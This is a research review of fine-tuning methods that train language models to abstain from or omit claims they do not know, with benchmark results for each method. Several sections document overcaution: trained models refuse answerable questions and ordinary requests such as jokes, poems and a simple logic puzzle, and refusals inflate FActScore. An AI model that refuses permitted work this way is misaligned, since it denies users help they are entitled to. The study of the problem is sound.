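At the best checkpoint, relabelling reduced correct answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Relabelling also made long training safer, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

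Relabelling can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* cites earlier work in which accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.1% to 28.6% after relabelling. The paper attributes such losses to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

The first arises when similar questions get different treatment. A model may have learned that O'Hare airport is in Chicago but not which city Chicago Rockford airport is in. If its internal representations of the two questions are nearly the same, training it to answer one and decline the other can lead it to decline both.

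The second problem arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Before fine-tuning, a model might wrongly say that one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United", so the developer changes the label to "I don't know". Partway through training, the model might by then be able to give the correct answer, three, but the demonstration still trains it to say "I don't know".

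The paper's method, CRaFT, looks for these changes by testing the model before and after a rehearsal run, a brief fine-tuning on the questions it already answers best. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's probability of giving the correct answer rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had started below one half. This figure includes rises of any size, so the model may still have been unable to answer many of these questions.

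CRaFT discards the questions the model got wrong but was improving on. From the rest of the wrong ones it relabels those with the least consistent answers, and it keeps the original answers to the known questions with the most consistent ones. The final training set has four relabeled questions for every unchanged one. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA were:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthful Helpfulness Score |
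|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 12.0 |
| Plain relabeling | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 |
| CRaFT without rehearsal | 49.1% | 18.0% | 32.9% | 12.8 |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 |

The Truthful Helpfulness Score simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = P_c - \frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}\,P_w$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers, and the superscript 0 marks the model before fine-tuning. Refusing at random reduces both shares in proportion and scores 0, so a positive score means that the refusals fall mostly on questions the model would have gotten wrong. The penalty depends on how good the model was to begin with. Here a wrong answer cancels two correct ones, but on Natural Questions, a harder set of real search queries, it cancels only 0.7 of one.

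CRaFT aims to reduce over-refusal, but the model trained with it abstained more often than the one trained with plain relabeling. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT gave fewer wrong answers in seven of eight comparisons and fewer correct answers in seven. Its refusals were better targeted, but users would still have received less help. Rehearsal raised the score in six of the eight comparisons. On TriviaQA it did so by increasing abstention, perhaps because CRaFT replaces the discarded questions with ones the model is less likely to learn, making the training signal for "I don't know" more consistent.

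The habit of admitting ignorance transferred poorly to Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on. CRaFT scored 0.4 on it, with 19.0% correct answers, while prompting the original model to admit ignorance scored 5.0, with 31.1% correct answers. A developer should therefore try the prompt before relabeling examples.

### Cutting single claims

Deleting a 200-token biography because of one unknown birth year wastes the rest of it, and relabelling it as a refusal teaches the model to decline a request it could mostly have handled. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) instead remove individual claims with a method called UNIT, which has another language model rewrite the response without them. Unlike token masking, a rewrite can drop the whole statement.

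UNIT finds unfamiliar claims with claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each token $x_j$ in a claim, it takes the model's most likely alternatives, and a language-inference model sorts them by whether they would keep the claim's meaning, contradict it or do neither. The token's score and the claim's uncertainty are

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P(x)}{\sum_{\text{same or contradictory}} P(x)}, \qquad U(C) = 1 - \prod_{x_j \in C} \text{CCP}(x_j)$$

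Suppose the claim is that John Estes was born in 1987, and after "born in" the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to 1987, 0.05 to other years and 0.30 to places such as Ohio. CCP leaves out the places because they don't contradict the year, so the token scores 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Its loss is still 0.8 because the sentence could have continued with a place. If 1987 had a probability of 0.02 and other years 0.38, the score would be 0.05. Unlike loss and entropy, CCP separates missing knowledge from a choice of wording, and it can be computed without a record of training.

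UNIT computes a claim's uncertainty from the product of its token scores, so longer claims tend to get higher uncertainty. A claim of 20 tokens that each score 0.98 gets an uncertainty of 0.33, although none of the tokens is doubtful. UNIT also treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar, so it removes a quarter of them even if the model had already learned nearly everything in the dataset.

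Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers from seven domains, with and without LIMA. They measured truthfulness as the share of true claims. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each response with one from a model trained on LIMA alone, and a score of 50 means a tie. The results for biographies with all of LFRQA were:

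| Model and data | Truthfulness, original | Truthfulness, UNIT | Informativeness, original | Informativeness, UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8% | 64.3% | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6% | 49.9% | 36.3 | 44.7 |

Truthfulness rose in every comparison, including those with smaller portions of LFRQA and on a second test about less familiar subjects. Informativeness fell in every comparison with Llama but rose in 11 of 16 with Qwen, so the loss isn't inevitable, and a stronger model may lose less. The gains after only three epochs also suggest that a short training run doesn't prevent the harm.

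A variant keeps the original response and adds a list of the uncertain claims at the end. This did not significantly change truthfulness or informativeness. Wu and colleagues scored the warnings by averaging the share of false claims that the model listed with the share of true claims that it left off the list. The models mostly scored between 51% and 55%, barely above the 50% that random warnings would score. Even flagging claims directly by CCP, with the best possible cutoff, rarely scored above 65%, because a model can be confident in a false claim and unsure of a true one.

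### Rewriting around the model's knowledge

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues compared UNIT with three other ways of limiting demonstrations to what a model knows. They used 3,468 demonstrations from OASST1, a crowd-written dataset, to fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Base for five epochs.

FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the human response with one that the pre-trained model generates when a request needs factual knowledge. It keeps the human response for other tasks, such as summarizing a text. The assumption is that the model's own responses contain only information it learned in pre-training.

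Evidence Rewrite does not make that assumption. It splits the model's response into claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and has another language model write a new response from the supported claims.

Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and probes the model on each claim in it. It treats a claim as known if at least two of the five probing questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. One demonstration included the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of total mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite removed the 85% figure and left the rest of the response unchanged.

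The probe also made mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became a capital in 1596, although nine of ten answers gave the right year, because the questions also asked for the city and three answers named the wrong one. Of the 8,199 claims it removed, 19% had no contradicting answer. The calls to GPT-5-mini cost about $44, or around $12,700 per million demonstrations, and the model being fine-tuned still has to answer all the questions.

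The results below are for 500 requests for biographies, plus an average over four general tests of programming, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions:

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share | FActScore | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 69.8 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 69.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 68.5 |
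| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 68.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 68.9 |

FLAME did not help, presumably because the model's own responses contain fabrications. Loss-based filters may have the same problem, since they tend to keep text like those responses. Checking the responses against Wikipedia helped, but UNIT did better still and kept almost all of the supported claims.

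### How refusals raise the score

Refusals count as fully supported in this version of FActScore. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the requests and an average share $s$ of the claims in its other responses is supported, then

$$\text{FActScore} = r + (1-r)\,s$$

For the model trained on the original data, $s$ is about 0.34. If it declined to write about 252 people chosen at random and wrote the same biographies as before for the others, its score would rise from 34 to about 67 without any improvement in its knowledge or judgment. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4, only about nine points higher.

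Other ways of measuring the gain give smaller numbers:

| Measure | Original data | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, refusals count as fully supported | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| FActScore, written biographies only | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| True claims, same 248 people for both models | 48.5% | 56.3% |

The comparison in the second row still gives Recall Rewrite an advantage, because its model declined to describe the people it knew least about. For the 248 people both models described, false claims fell from 15.6 to 8.0 per biography and true claims fell from 14.7 to 10.3.

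But most of the refusals for biographies were justified. The other model answered 248 of the 252 requests that Recall Rewrite's model declined, and in 224 of those answers, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. On a broader test covering subjects such as places and products, the refusals were less accurate. Recall Rewrite's model declined 55 of 500 requests, including one about the drug Lovenox, for which all 21 claims in the other model's response were correct.

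The number of refusals also depended on how many the developer put into the training data. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66 biographies and its FActScore fell to 49.7. Excluding those refusals, it scored about 42 with 2,989 supported claims, while UNIT scored 43 with 5,043. Once refusals were less common, probing every claim at the default setting had no clear advantage over UNIT's confidence score, CCP, which takes less compute. Stricter probe settings did somewhat better. This is encouraging for other signals that take little compute, although CCP accounts for the meaning of alternatives and a plain loss does not.

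A fairer evaluation separates good refusals from bad ones. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, found FActScore unsuitable for "I don't know" responses and had three annotators classify the answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a television from passages of its manual. Adding 100 demonstrations in which the passage lacked the answer raised the number of good responses from 82 to 91 out of 100. Those 91 included 31 justified refusals, and the model made no unjustified ones. The model was given the passage, so this doesn't test recall, but the same categories would work for facts it has to recall.

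### Changing only the share of known claims

Comparisons between methods vary several things at once, such as who wrote the responses and how many are refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three models on the same requests, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each, and changed only which claims the answers contained. Claims that require no knowledge stayed in every version. The results for biographies were:

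| Known share of claims that require knowledge | Claims per training response | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 requests and another only 4. Unknown claims in the other demonstrations evidently taught that model to answer anyway. This supports the guessing conjecture more directly than a drop in accuracy on known facts, because it shows a change in whether the model answers.

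Making half the claims unknown did nearly as much harm as making all of them unknown, so a filter that misses many unknown claims may achieve little. Longer responses don't explain the result, since the most truthful model was trained on the longest ones.

The experiment also shows that unknown claims are not the only cause. The model trained on data with no known claims had a supported share of 39.1%, slightly higher than the 36.0% for the model trained on the original data, in which most claims were known. The rewritten data was smaller and included 302 refusals, and either difference could have helped. Becker and colleagues ran this test on one model and one dataset.

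### Refusing questions that have answers

UnknownBench tests whether a model refuses questions that have no answer. In its three parts, the unanswerable questions contain false premises (FalseQA), invented concepts (NEC) or made-up nouns substituted into real questions (RefuNQ). Half of the questions in each part are answerable. Precision is the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. Because there are as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, the share of answerable questions refused is recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

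| Test | Precision, original | Precision, Recall Rewrite | Recall, original | Recall, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, original | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83.1% | 74.0% | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 79.0% | 71.4% | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 67.7% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite led the model to refuse more unanswerable questions, but it also roughly doubled refusals of answerable ones. Some of these refusals may be justified, since a small model may not have learned the facts needed to answer.

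Other refusals are plainly mistakes. Recall Rewrite lowered the general average by only 0.9 points, but the model trained on its data refused 30 of the 541 prompts on the instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and opinions. On the prompts it didn't refuse, it did as well as the model trained on the original data. It learned to refuse from the training data, where the rewriter had replaced 302 responses with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information". In 114 of those cases, the probe had removed at most a quarter of the claims that require knowledge. One of the refused requests was a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten pizza. A rule against refusing when no information is missing would prevent the clearest of these errors.

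Later training stages may be a better way to increase refusals without losing supported claims. In the official versions of OLMo 3 7B, preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, raised refusals from 9 to 200 and supported claims from 4,638 to 5,230. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same pre-trained model, raised refusals from 3 to 120 but reduced supported claims from 5,347 to 3,730. The training data differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits Schulman's and Goldberg's view that SFT alone is not enough.

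### Filters based on training dynamics

Before fine-tuning, these methods choose which examples to edit by questioning the model, checking its answers or measuring its confidence. No well-known study appears to filter SFT data by learning time, average loss or another training-dynamics score and then measure both honesty and helpfulness.

CRaFT comes closest with its rehearsal run, but it relies on knowledge probes rather than training losses. *GRAIT* (2025) selects demonstrations for refusal training by their gradients. Gradients are also a by-product of training, but a gradient at one moment doesn't show how late a model learns an example. Loss truncation filters by loss, but its tests covered summarization and similar tasks, where a source text supplies the facts.

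The results so far suggest that deletion is the safest response to an uncertain late-learning flag on a short factual question. A mistaken deletion loses one demonstration, while a mistaken "I don't know" label teaches the model to refuse a question it can answer, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels. A developer could therefore delete flagged questions by default and relabel only those that a knowledge probe confirms the model can't answer. For long responses, a developer could use the flag to choose which claims to probe, rather than delete the whole response and lose many known claims.

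### Controls for a fair test

Filtering changes the amount of data, the mix of tasks and the length of the responses, and each of these can affect factuality. A test of a training-dynamics filter would need comparison runs that isolate them:

| Comparison run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Delete equally many demonstrations at random within each question type | The gain comes from a smaller dataset |
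| Train every version for the same number of weight updates | The filtered run simply ended sooner |
| Cut as many known claims as the filter cuts unknown ones | The gain comes from shorter responses |
| Relabel equally many randomly chosen questions | The model only learned to refuse more often |
| Filter by the loss before fine-tuning | The record of training adds nothing |
| Stop training on the unfiltered data at its best checkpoint | Early stopping would do as well |

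Work on other kinds of training shows that such controls are practical. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every sentence about certain subjects during continued pre-training, and accuracy on facts about those subjects fell. Removing a similar amount of other text barely changed accuracy, so the smaller volume of data did not cause the drop. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) filtered long reasoning demonstrations while keeping the total number of training steps fixed. It also included control groups, which did worse than training on the full data, and tested whether dropping the longest demonstrations could explain the gain from filtering.

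Suppose a filter cuts three unknown claims from a 20-claim biography. To control for length, a second version of the biography should keep those claims and omit three known claims of similar length. The same rewriter should produce both versions, because a rewriter may also change the style or remove more than it should. Both versions then teach the model to write 17-claim biographies, so a difference in fabrication is more likely to come from the unknown claims.

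The evaluation, like a validation set for early stopping, should cover both known facts and unfamiliar subjects. It should report abstentions separately from wrong answers. For long responses, it should count true and false claims on the same requests for every model, and have a judge rate helpfulness without regard to truth. It should also include requests that need no factual knowledge, such as writing a joke, because a model that has learned to decline questions about obscure people may also decline these.
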